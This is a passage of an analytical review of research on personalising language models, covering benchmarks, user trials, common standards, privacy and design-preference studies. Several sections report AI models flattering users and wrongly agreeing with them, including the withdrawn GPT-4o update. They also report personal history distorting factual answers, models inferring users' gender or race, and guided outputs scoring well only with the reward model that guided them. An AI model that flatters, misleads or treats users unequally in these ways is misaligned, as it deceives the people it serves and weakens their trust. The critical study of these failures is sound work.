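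Pref-LaMP is a weak test of taste. If an author has written about bird migration and the rejected title comes from another paper on bird migration, someone who knew nothing about the author could usually pick the right title by comparing both with the abstract. The shared model probably did something similar, which would explain how it reached 85% without any information about the author. To isolate taste, both titles would have to fit the same abstract, with one plain and the other witty, for example. Rezk and colleagues first used rejected titles written by a language model, but a simple classifier could spot them. Using real titles from other papers fixed that problem but made it possible to choose the right title by matching it to the abstract.

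The score for written titles has a similar weakness. A model given no information about the author scored 45.5, so most of the overlap comes from the subject of the paper. Adding the author's past examples raised the score by up to 3.4 points, but some of that gain could come from technical vocabulary or from showing the model how academic titles usually look. Testing with examples from a different author in the same field would show how much of the gain was personal.

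Policy accuracy, as defined, is also calculated inconsistently across methods. The guided score is a sum of token log-probabilities, which favours short responses because each extra token lowers the total. The scores for the unguided model and for in-context examples are averages per token, so they don't have this bias. Some of the apparent damage from guidance may therefore be an effect of length.

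### Choosing among complete answers

A personalised scorer looks much more successful in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026). The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model write 64 candidate texts for each request, with information about the user in the prompt, and then tried to pick the one closest to what the user had written. Their nine datasets cover headlines, paper titles, tweets, answers to open-ended questions and explanations of why a product or place would suit someone.

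Closeness to the user's text was measured by ROUGE-L, which counts the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. When ROUGE-L was also used to choose among the candidates, the chosen text kept getting closer to the user's as the number of candidates grew. Four general reward models, trained to judge overall quality, mostly failed to find those texts. On eight of the nine datasets, the best reward model captured less than 12% of the possible gain over taking one candidate at random.

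The researchers' own ranker has only 2.8 million parameters. It gives each candidate a single score, using numbers the language model has already computed for the request, the user's profile and that candidate. It beat the best general reward model on all nine datasets, by 1.0 to 4.8 points on a 100-point scale.

This doesn't contradict Rezk and colleagues, because both the task and the training differed. The ranker scores finished texts, whereas reward-guided decoding has to score unfinished ones. When Ma and colleagues used their ranker to steer the writing instead, it usually did no better than choosing among two to four candidates, and on headlines it did worse than an ordinary single sample. The ranker had also learned from texts labelled with their ROUGE-L similarity to the user's own writing, the same measure used in the test, while the general reward models had learned something else.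 When the researchers retrained one of those models on the same labels, it beat the ranker on every dataset. The ranker also did best on BLEU, a measure of shared phrases that wasn't used in its training, so it hadn't merely learned the quirks of ROUGE-L, though both measures reward overlap with the user's text.

In a control experiment on the explanations, the researchers gave each user's ranker another user's information, and did the same with personalised reward models such as VPL and GPO. The swap changed the result by at most 0.08 points for any trained method, whereas the ranker's lead over the best general reward model on the Amazon explanations was 4.8 points. Almost all of that lead must therefore come from what the ranker learned about how such texts usually look, which a shared ranker could learn too.

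Ma and colleagues argue that personalisation has already happened before the ranking step, because the language model is given the user's profile when it generates the candidates. This is consistent with the success of in-context examples in Rezk and colleagues' study. Confirming it would require swapping the profiles before the model generates the candidates.

### What LaMP's gains show

Some of these datasets come from LaMP, the benchmark of personal labels and writing described earlier. Papers on personalisation often cite the gains models make on LaMP when they can see a user's history. In LaMP's headline task, a model receives a new article by a user and three of the user's earlier articles with their headlines, and has to reproduce the headline the user wrote for the new one.

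A gain on this task shows that access to the user's history helps. It doesn't show that pooling destroyed a preference, because the test changes the information the model receives and keeps its training the same. A model trained on a pooled objective can also imitate three old headlines it is given. To measure the loss from pooling, a researcher would have to give two models the same history and train one on pooled preference comparisons and the other on comparisons labelled by user.

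A user's history could also help for reasons other than taste. A journalist's past headlines may show a newspaper's house style, and a past tweet on the same subject may supply a name or a hashtag.

### What Personalized RewardBench measures

*Personalized RewardBench* looks at answers that users would want to read, using 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes from a different user, with a list of points that the user wanted covered. For each one, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered those points and another that avoided them. Human annotators rated the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's needs, and the second kind about 1.5. The paper's main result is that no reward model scored above 76% in any subject area.

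Gemini 3 Flash was also the most accurate judge, at 72.4% on the arts, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. However, the models in this test saw only the question and the two answers, with no information about the user, so a score below 76% doesn't show that they would fail to personalise with the right information. They did better than chance partly because one person's needs overlap with everyone's. The answers that avoided the user's points were also somewhat less helpful in general, scoring between 4.3 and 4.6, compared with 4.9 or more for the other answers.

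Adding a user's past questions to the input lowered accuracy. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above its original level, when a separate model first used this history to predict which points the user would care about. A language model given the true list of these points agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of pairs. The difficulty therefore seems to be working out what a user needs, since models can recognise a suitable answer once they have that information.

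The researchers also tested whether their benchmark predicts how much a reward model improves a language model's answers. Across six reward models, the rank correlation was 0.26 when the reward model chose among 16 answers and 0.37 when it was used to train the language model. Earlier personalised benchmarks scored between 0.03 and 0.14. The paper calls its benchmark a faithful predictor, but with six models a rank correlation would have to be nearly 0.9 to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

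### Circular scores

Personalisation can easily look successful when the same reward model both guides the answers and grades them. Rezk and colleagues tested this on Pref-LaMP. GenARM, a shared reward model designed for guided decoding, scored the titles it had guided above the unguided ones 99.8% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model. Measured against the original human-written titles, the guided titles were slightly worse than the unguided ones, at 45.2 against 45.5. The other shared model scored its guided titles higher 99.9% of the time, but they gained only half a point when measured against the original titles.

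These win rates show that the language model learned to write answers that the reward model grades highly. If the reward model wrongly predicts that Karl likes bullet points, guided answers will contain more of them and their grade will rise.

Using a different grader avoids the most direct form of this problem. To test language models trained with P-GenRM, Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a user's past preferences and had them rate new answers from 1 to 5. P-GenRM can't directly inflate those ratings, but the judges still have to predict what the user would think, and all three may be wrong in the same way about what a personalised answer looks like.

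### Language models as stand-ins for users

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) took real conversations from 50 users, extracted facts about each user, and had language models and three human annotators select the facts that should affect the answer to a new question. Each annotator selected about 20% of the facts, while the language models selected 40% to 60%. One model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a request for a basic definition.

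Five language models then wrote answers using only the facts that most annotators had considered relevant. The annotators judged 54.6% of these answers to be no better than generic ones. That figure includes ties, so many of the answers may have been just as good. All the AI judges gave higher ratings than the people did, and even the best judge's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.37 with theirs. Several judges rated answers higher if they mentioned a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", while people were indifferent to this. Models that wrote such phrases more often tended to reward them more when judging. The annotators weren't the users, though, so the study measures whether personalisation seems appropriate to other people.

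For *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a research assistant that infers a scientist's interests from papers the scientist selects. It did well in their automated tests, but interviews with 21 researchers who had tried it revealed nine kinds of error that those tests had missed, such as overstating a user's expertise. The researchers were satisfied with 73% of its profiles, suggestions and reports. AI judges never predicted the researchers' ratings better than a rule that always gave the most common rating. Balepur and colleagues also found that only two of 31 papers on personalisation at a leading 2025 conference included studies of real end users.

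In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues compared simulated users with the people they imitated. GPT-4o received each participant's profile and ranked the same four conversations as the participant. Averaged over all participants, its scores for the models were almost perfectly correlated with the human scores. But it identified a given person's favourite only 40% of the time, where chance would give 25% and the person's own ratings matched their ranking 69% of the time. It also ranked the pooled model above the personalised one, while people ranked them the other way round. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it identified the favourite 32% of the time. It ranked the first-listed model best in 45% of those trials and the last-listed model best in 7%.

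Simulated users can therefore help rule out a bad model, but they are unreliable for judging whether an answer suits one person. Models also behave differently with them. When real people flattered the model, it became more flattering, but when simulated users did so, it became less flattering. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also found errors outside personalisation. In tests of AI agents, simulated users made the hardest tasks look harder than they were for real Americans, and moderately hard tasks look easier.

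Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, gave an evaluator a short memory of each user and adjusted its scores after training. This evaluator matched human satisfaction ratings more closely than general AI judges did. A developer could use such a tool to narrow down the candidates before asking people to judge them.

### Trials with real users

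PRISM-X is the most direct test so far of personalised training against pooled training. Its 530 participants had all contributed to PRISM two years earlier. Kirk and colleagues used PRISM's data to train one version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with ordinary DPO on everyone's comparisons, and another with P-RLHF. They also included the original Llama model and a version that had a description of the user in its prompt. Participants talked to all four without knowing which was which:

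| Model | Chosen after the first answer | Rating compared with the original model, out of 100 | Extra weekly price participants would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 | $0.43 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 | $0.33 |
| Original model | 22.0% | – | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Pooled training produced three-quarters of the improvement in ratings. Knowing the user's identity added a statistically significant 1.46 points, but after a full conversation, neither trained model was ranked first significantly more often than the other.

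Answer length partly explains these results. The two trained models wrote longer first answers than the original, and every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of a participant choosing an answer by about 1.6. After adjusting for length, the personalised model kept a clear advantage over the original, while the pooled model lost more of its advantage. The prompted model wrote the shortest answers, which explains much of its poor result.

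That poor result also seems to conflict with Rezk and colleagues' advice to put a user's examples in the prompt, but Kirk and colleagues used demographic details or a written summary instead of examples. They also warn that their prompts were basic and their models small. Participants rated the versions with a summary of their preferences 59 on average, and those with only demographic details 52.

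Kirk and colleagues suggest another reason, besides the limits of PRISM's data, why personal data added so little. Different people tend to ask about different things, so a pooled model can learn which answers suit the people who usually ask a certain kind of question. It can then adapt to them without knowing who they are.

The newest large trial, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), tested giving a chatbot information about its users rather than training it on their preferences. For five consecutive days, 992 people asked the chatbot for relationship advice. It had summaries of earlier conversations for one group, answers to a long questionnaire for another, and no information about the third. The first two groups clearly noticed the personalisation, but they didn't feel closer to the chatbot than the third group did, or rate it as more competent, useful or appropriate.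 Ratings of its competence and usefulness rose over the five days in all three groups, so researchers who followed only personalised users could have mistaken an effect of familiarity for an effect of personalisation.

After the first session, both personalised groups said they were less likely to follow the advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know someone too soon may feel intrusive. But the group with conversation summaries had no earlier conversations to summarise at that point, so its result must come from the chatbot's different instructions. The researchers designed the trial to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed a gain as small as the one in PRISM-X.

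Smaller or narrower tests have been more favourable. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, participants preferred a personalised assistant's response to a non-personalised one in 62% of comparisons. *ICEBREAKER for Conversational Agents* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a live test at ByteDance of personalised opening questions that users could click to start a conversation. Clicks rose by 9.4%, and the number of days people used the product rose by 0.18%. Clicks show that the questions attracted attention, but a user might click on a question about heat pumps and still dislike the answer.

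### A minimum test

A test is convincing only if the users themselves rate answers to new questions without knowing which model wrote them. The developer should compare at least four versions of the same language model: one trained on pooled comparisons, that model with the user's past choices in its prompt, one personalised to the user, and one personalised to somebody else. The answers should be similar in length unless length is one of the preferences being tested.

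The last version is the one that researchers most often leave out. These invented average ratings show why it matters:

| Version | Mostly general improvement | Personal improvement | Prompt works as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Pooled, with the user's examples | 61 | 61 | 65 |
| Personalised to this user | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Personalised to another user | 64 | 58 | 58 |

The personalised version beats the pooled one by 5 points in every column. In the first column, a version personalised for someone else does nearly as well, so most of the gain comes from changes that suit people in general. In the second and third, the gain depends on matching the version to the user, but in the third the developer could get the same result without training a personalised model.

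The swapped version can't replace the pooled one as a comparison, because a wrong profile can make answers worse than no profile. If users rated their own version 60 and a stranger's 50, the model would be using personal information, but it would be no better than a pooled model that also scored 60. Ruth and another user who prefers short answers could swap profiles without noticing, so the developer should assign profiles at random and separately test pairs of users whose past choices conflict.

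The trial also has to be large enough. With 530 people, PRISM-X could measure the difference between its personalised and original models to within about 1.3 points. A similar trial with 50 people would have a margin of error of about 4 points, too wide to detect the 1.46-point gain from personal data.

The developer should report results for each user as well as the average. If 80% of users gain 3 points and the other 20% lose 5, the average still rises by 1.4 points. A few ratings per person are too noisy to show who gained, so the developer can collect more ratings or group users before the trial, for example by how often they agree with the majority. Any group that does worse with personalisation can then keep the shared model.

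## Deciding what stays the same for every user

If personalisation serves a group badly, a developer can keep that group on the shared model. Some behaviour may also need to stay the same for every user because it shouldn't depend on a user's preferences.

One argument for common standards is that they make accountability easier. A regulator who tests a shared model learns how it treats everybody, but testing a personalised model from a blank account shows only how it treats new users. Common standards also support equal treatment. Two tenants who ask about their rights should get equally good answers, whatever the model guesses about their incomes. People also need shared facts. Neighbours can argue usefully about a heating subsidy if they start from the same figures, which is harder if each has an assistant that picks figures to suit their views.

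Gârbacea replies that this is a false choice, because a model can vary its style and emphasis and still keep one standard of accuracy, safety and ethics. Ruth and Karl can read explanations of different lengths without disagreeing about how a heat pump works. This is true of style, but emphasis is harder to separate from accuracy. Any two-sentence answer leaves things out, and a model that chooses what to omit based on the reader's opinions can mislead without writing anything false.

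Shared models also pose risks to public debate. Gârbacea cites research in which prolonged use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question.

### Who sets the limits

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, list the risks of personalisation beside its benefits, because the two often have the same cause. A more useful assistant may make people dependent on it, and a more sympathetic one may lead them to reveal more about themselves. The risks also depend on the method of personalisation. Inferring a user's traits from conversation makes profiling more likely, while relying on explicit ratings is more likely to reinforce narrow tastes. The list doesn't rank the risks by probability or severity, so a developer can't use it to decide which to deal with first.

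Kirk and colleagues propose limits in three layers. The top layer is the law, which restricts content such as child abuse material and incitement to genocide. Each organisation then adds its own limits. One company might let users align a model with far-left or far-right politics, while another allows only centrist positions. Users choose freely within what remains, and nobody can loosen a limit set in a layer above their own. The 2023 version of the framework also allows for requirements, such as presenting several views on whether cannabis should be legal.

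The 2023 paper leaves open how organisations should decide which rules belong in which layer, beyond what the law forbids. This matters for accuracy because a false statement about heat pumps is usually legal, so whether a model may tell users what they want to hear would depend on company policy.

Gârbacea suggests a principle for drawing the line. Users may adjust behaviour that mainly affects themselves, but not behaviour that affects others:

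| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Suitable for personalisation | Style, tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| Needs safeguards | Value-laden or sensitive topics, vulnerable users, emotionally charged situations |
| Same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, misinformation, content that harms third parties |

The classes are sensible, but the principle doesn't explain all of them. If Ruth buys the wrong heating system because of a false answer, most of the harm falls on her, so under the principle she could choose to be misinformed. A better reason to protect accuracy is that she can't see the error, so liking the answer doesn't mean she chose to believe something false.

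The first class can also affect the third. In the earlier gene-editing example, only the answer given to the bioethicist included a warning about off-target effects, so whether users received the warning depended on their level of expertise.

### Whether anyone is worse off

Gârbacea claims that personalisation is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else's service worse. This is true if the developer knows each user's reward exactly. Let $\pi_s$ be the shared model and $\pi_u$ the model that earns the highest expected reward for user $u$. Then, by definition,

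$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_u}\big[r(x,y,u)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_s}\big[r(x,y,u)\big]$$

In practice, the developer has only an estimate of $r$, so the inequality may not hold. PRISM-X's participants gave lower ratings to a model whose prompt described them than to the original model. Some personalised reward models were also less accurate than a shared one for minority users, the people Gârbacea most wants to help.

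She supports her case with gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, but these are averages, so some users may still have been worse off. A developer could come closer to making her claim true by personalising only for users whose blind ratings improve. Even then, the claim would cover only users' own preferences, not harm to other people.

Gârbacea's most convincing reply to other objections is on cost, since adapters and shared components have made storage cheap. She answers the objection that most people are already satisfied by saying that they have never tried anything better. That is fair, but when people could make that comparison in PRISM-X, personal data added little to the gain from pooled training.

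Some critics say that preferences are too unstable to learn, and Gârbacea answers that this calls for better modelling. That works for Karl's preference for short answers on busy mornings, since a model could learn to recognise those mornings, but not for someone who would choose differently between the same two answers next week for no particular reason. Other critics want developers to improve general ability first. She replies that personalisation is part of performance for many uses. For example, an explanation doesn't help a beginner who can't follow it. But the two goals compete if personal information makes a model less accurate.

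Her reply on manipulation is the weakest. She argues that shared models also manipulate people, by making them more alike, so developers should ask how to influence users responsibly. But outsiders can study a shared model's influence because it puts the same pressure on everyone, whereas a personalised model could exploit one person's weaknesses without anyone else noticing.

The evidence for such an effect is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study in which personalising political arguments had little effect compared with other changes to the model, and another in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than generic ones. At the end of their own five-day trial, participants listed new uses for a household object with a chatbot's help. Neither personalised group accepted more of the chatbot's impossible suggestions than the control group. The group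 whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations did accept more of the plausible suggestions, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested whether personal information makes it worse. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular invented user, and labelled in advance whether each message's claim deserved agreement. An AI grader, which matched human judgments about 92% of the time, counted how often models failed to challenge claims that needed correcting.

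A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed directly before the message, raised that rate by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. The rate rose in every model, by as little as 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and as much as 21.4 in GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone wasn't the cause. When a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message, the profile's effect fell to 3.9 points.

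The users were synthetic and the messages were written to provoke agreement, so this stress test doesn't estimate how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. How a user wrote mattered more than the profile. When given no personal information, models wrongly agreed 34% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of the time with users who seemed open to it.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students used a study chatbot for their everyday questions, making 90 queries each on average. The researchers then asked five models about ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong. The changes below are in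 percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic answers, no context | Change with the student's chats | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The memory profiles summarised the same chats, yet they had a much larger effect in three of the models. The prompt that contained the profile also told the model to personalise its answer, which may explain much of the difference. If so, a developer could remove part of the problem by rewriting one prompt. Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic even after conversations unrelated to the student, so some of its increase came from the length of the context.

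Models can also learn to flatter from pooled feedback. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users so excessively that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI first blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. It later explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Users who tried the update before its release had liked it. OpenAI hadn't fitted the model to individual preferences, so keeping a pooled objective doesn't prevent sycophancy.

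Pooled comparisons don't always push in this direction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded three public preference datasets and found that the preferred response was only slightly more likely to be the more agreeable one. In Anthropic's data it was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, while in Community Alignment the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user's claim was correct. But when users made mistaken moral claims, voters in Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable response by 23 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

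AI judges can introduce the same bias. The researchers asked an AI model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoided correcting users' factual errors. They selected 20 values likely to have this effect and used each set of instructions to train a small Llama model. The trained models wrongly agreed 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite of each value.

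### Getting facts wrong

Personal information can also distort answers that have nothing to do with the user. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) matched 500 users' chat histories with factual questions on similar topics, whose answers weren't in the histories. Three small open models answered only 9%, 40% and 30% of these questions correctly when the prompt included relevant parts of the user's history.

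The researchers then added a detector that uses the model's internal activations to estimate whether the history is distorting the answer. When the estimated risk is high, the method removes the history's effect on those activations. Factual accuracy rose to about 80% in all three models, while accuracy on questions that needed the history fell by less than 3 points.

These figures probably exaggerate the danger in ordinary use. The prompt told the models to answer from the relevant chat history, which is bad advice when the history doesn't contain the answer. The researchers also chose questions likely to cause confusion. A more convincing result is that accuracy fell in all three models as they received more of the history.

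Sun and colleagues also simulated teaching. Small language models played students, and larger ones taught them facts they didn't know. Students with personalised teachers scored 10.5% lower on average. However, the ordinary teachers were told to explain each step as if to a beginner, while the personalised ones had to be concise. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the history from that of a shorter explanation.

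Checking only a model's final answer may miss changes in its reasoning. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' written reasoning with and without stored user details such as age, occupation or disability. The details caused medium to large shifts in the values that the reasoning drew on, even when the answers still looked plausible. The questions had no single correct answer, so a shift wasn't necessarily an error. But a user who asks whether to change careers might get different advice because of a disability without knowing that it played a part.

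### Guessing who the user is

A model may also personalise based on things the user never mentioned. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) generated 14,000 conversations in which simulated users asked three small open models about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. They trained classifiers to read each model's internal representation of the user. All three models inferred demographic traits, especially gender and race, from stereotyped topics. For some groups, the inference persisted even after users had described themselves differently, so a man who asked about clothing design might still be represented as a woman. Steering the model's activations towards the stated identity largely corrected this.

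Neplenbroek and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a model gave longer and more detailed answers to users it inferred were men than to those it inferred were women. Ruth could therefore get short answers because she asked for them, or because a model inferred her gender from her name. The answers would look the same, but she would have chosen the personalisation only if she had asked for it. A developer can check whether such inferences affect the answers by changing the user's name or hobbies, keeping the stated preferences fixed, and seeing whether the answers change.

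Models can also treat users unequally when given an explicit profile. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested 15 models on their understanding of emotions, using questions whose correct answers didn't depend on the user. Adding a user profile significantly changed the scores of 11 models, and answers changed more often when the profile described someone disadvantaged. This supports the case for common standards, since a model could meet its average accuracy target and still give some groups worse answers.

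Personalisation also creates a privacy risk. Gârbacea warns that apparently harmless preferences about style and content could reveal a person's politics, health or finances. The closest experimental evidence comes from conversations, which contain much more than a preference profile does. Jain and colleagues asked two models to guess students' political views from their chats. The students judged the guesses accurate 71% of the time for GPT-4.1 mini and 45% for Claude Sonnet 4. Where the guesses were accurate, the models' explanations of political topics moved closer to the students' views.

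A preference profile could reveal information in the same way, through several weak clues. Suppose 10% of users have a certain illness, and 60% of them prefer answers that mention side effects, compared with 20% of everyone else. Knowing that a user has this preference raises the chance that they have the illness to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = 25\%$$

A second independent preference with the same rates would raise it to 50%, and a third to 75%. These numbers are invented, and each real preference would add less because real preferences overlap. But the example shows why a user vector can be sensitive even if none of its entries is labelled "health".

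Remembering users may also encourage them to reveal more about themselves. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, the number of personal details in people's messages rose faster when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Participants' reports of how much they had disclosed showed no such difference, so they may not have noticed that they were revealing more.

### What users can change now

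OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave and ranks instructions by who gives them. Some rules apply whatever a business or user asks for. Others, such as those on tone and format, are defaults that users can change. The February 2025 version says that the facts in an answer to an objective question shouldn't depend on how the user phrased it, and that the model shouldn't change its position just to agree with someone. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update two months later, so writing a rule down doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it.

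Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also combines fixed limits with adjustable defaults. No user or business can get help with weapons capable of mass casualties. Users can ask for crude language or harsh feedback. They can also tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, as long as nothing indicates they are at risk. Businesses that build products on Claude can adjust more, but they can't stop it from directing people to emergency services when a life is in danger.

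The rule about professional help comes closest to what a personalised model needs. It allows advice to seek such help to be fixed in some cases and adjustable in others, because advice that only annoys one user could protect another.

### Health advice without caveats

Suppose Ruth has told her assistant that she dislikes caveats, and asks how much paracetamol she can take for a headache. The usual advice for adults in the UK is one or two 500 mg tablets at a time, at least four hours apart, and no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. An assistant might add several other sentences, and the developer has to decide which of them Ruth's preference can remove:

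| Possible addition | Decision |
|---|---|
| "I am an AI, not a doctor." | Leave out |
| People respond differently to medicines. | Leave out |
| Many cold and flu remedies contain paracetamol, which counts towards the limit. | Keep |
| Ask a pharmacist first if you weigh under 50 kg or have liver or kidney problems. | Keep, unless the model knows that it doesn't apply |

A sentence stays in every user's answer if leaving it out could lead someone to take a dangerous dose. Only the last two might change what Ruth does. Her answer can still be three short sentences. Karl's might also explain how the liver breaks the drug down, but it would include the same limits and warnings.

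The same standard can require different answers for different users. If the assistant knows that Ruth has liver disease, repeating the usual dose would be a mistake, so personal information makes the answer safer here. If she says she has already taken twelve tablets today, the answer should begin by telling her to get urgent medical help, even if she feels well. Her dislike of caveats can then affect only the wording.

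A reward model trained on Ruth's choices wouldn't make these distinctions by itself. If she often rejected answers containing empty disclaimers, the model could learn to penalise every warning. Gârbacea treats the choice between direct answers and careful caveats as a legitimate difference between users, but in health advice, following a preference for directness can remove information the user needs.

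Adding a safety score to the personal reward only partly solves the problem. Suppose Ruth's predicted reward is 3 for an answer that omits the warning about cold remedies and 1 for an answer that includes it, and their safety scores are 0 and 1. If the two scores have equal weight, the unsafe answer wins by 3 to 2. Giving safety three times the weight would reverse the result, but not for a user with a stronger dislike of warnings. A firm constraint avoids this trade-off:

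$$\max_y\; r(x,y,u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(x,y,h) \ge s_{\min}$$

Here $s$ measures safety, $s_{\min}$ is the lowest acceptable score, and $h$ contains relevant facts about the user's health but none of their preferences about style. Ruth's preferences then affect only the choice among answers that pass the check. But if the developer fitted the check to pooled comparisons from annotators who liked disclaimers, it might wrongly reject Ruth's short answer for leaving out the sentence about not being a doctor. It would be safer to have pharmacists specify which warnings an answer about paracetamol needs.

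## Applying the finding outside chat

People also train image generators, robots and systems that design interfaces on preferences, and part of the argument against pooling applies to all of them. A shared predictor can't give Ruth and Karl different answers, whether they are comparing chatbot responses, pictures, jokes or the movements of a robot arm.

Developers can't assume that pooling preferences loses as much in other products as it does in chat. People may differ more consistently about paintings than about login pages, and a developer has to measure that for each kind of product. The number of judgments needed from each person may also change. Personalisation also requires a system that can produce something different for each user. A language model can easily write a shorter answer, but a login page leaves little to vary, and everyone who passes a billboard sees the same one.

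### Twenty designers and 600 pairs of screens

*DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), a study of phone screens, makes one of the most direct claims for personal models outside chat. The study used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate four versions of each of 100 screens. Twenty designers judged all 600 pairs of versions of the same screen, giving 12,000 judgments. For each pair, they chose the better screen and said whether it was slightly or much better, and they couldn't choose a tie.

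Two randomly chosen designers picked the same screen 62.4% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25. The two figures are nearly equivalent, because chance agreement between two equally popular options is 50%, and 62.4% is about a quarter of the way from 50% to 100%. Agreement was highest for forms, at 72%, and lowest for login, camera, media-player and terms pages, at 54% to 57%.

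Thirteen of the designers also explained their choices on the 106 most evenly divided pairs. They disagreed about whether screens should be light or dark and how many options a screen should show at once. Some liked large photographs, while others thought pictures distracted from the task.

In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) used the same judgments to test whether these reasons were stable. They repeatedly split the screens into random halves and compared each person's explanations across the halves. People who stressed readability over visual polish in one half usually did so in the other, with a median correlation of 0.92. The correlation for light versus dark themes was 0.53, typically based on only seven people.

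This suggests that part of the disagreement reflects lasting taste. It doesn't show how often people repeat their choices, which is needed to estimate the room for personalisation. Participants kept 92.7% of their original choices while writing their explanations, but they could see those choices on the screen.

The two papers also describe the participants differently. The first says that all 20 had at least a year of professional experience and took about 90 minutes to make the comparisons. The second says that they ranged from students who had taken one introductory course to people with design-related jobs, and that the comparisons took two and a half to four hours. So it is unclear how well the results apply to professional designers. Either way, few ordinary users would make 600 comparisons.

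### Whether the personal models really won

Peng and colleagues trained UIClip, a model that scores the design of a screenshot, either on one designer's judgments or on everyone's. They also tested GPT-5, with and without examples of past judgments. These are the average results on each designer's held-out judgments:

| Model | Picked the right screen | Also got the strength right |
|---|---|---|
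| UIClip, one designer's 360 labels | 60.2% | 34.4% |
| UIClip, 360 labels drawn from all designers | 56.7% | 32.8% |
| UIClip, all 7,200 labels | 57.5% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5, eight of the designer's own judgments | 58.9% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5, eight averaged judgments | 57.6% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5, no examples | 57.7% | 31.4% |

Peng and colleagues conclude that personal models consistently do better than a pooled model, even one trained on 20 times as many examples. But all the designers judged the same 360 pairs of screens, so the pooled model's 7,200 labels added information about how much the designers disagreed, but no new designs. A company that pooled data from 20 customers would normally get many new designs as well.

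The pooled model was also nearly 7 points more accurate at predicting the strength of the preference. This is a limited success for pooling, because designers used the scale so differently. One called 6% of their preferences slight and another 99.5%. The personal model was less accurate than always answering that the second screen was slightly better, which would be right 38.6% of the time across the whole dataset.

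The personal model led the pooled model by 2.7 points on the simpler question of which screen was better, but the paper gives no margin of error. If the two UIClip models gave different answers on 40% of the 2,400 test judgments and every judgment were independent, the margin would be about 2.5 points. The real margin is probably wider, because all 20 designers judged the same 120 test pairs. GPT-5, which was given none of the designers' judgments, did about as well as the pooled model, so the pooled model was not a strong baseline.

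The larger difficulty is that all these models were less accurate than a shared model could be. Designers agreed with each other 62.4% of the time, so by the agreement bound, the best shared model would be between 62% and 75% accurate. Copying a random colleague's choice on the same pair would match a designer's choice 62.4% of the time, which is better than any model in the table.

Figures in the 2026 paper allow a closer estimate. Participants sided with the majority in 66.9% of their slight preferences and 77.7% of their strong ones. About three-quarters of preferences were slight, so the majority's choice matched the individual's about 70% of the time. Each person's own vote counted toward the majority, which inflates this figure a little, and the test pairs may have been easier or harder than average. Even so, a single model that always picked the majority's choice might have beaten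 the pooled UIClip model by around 12 points, several times the gain from personal training.

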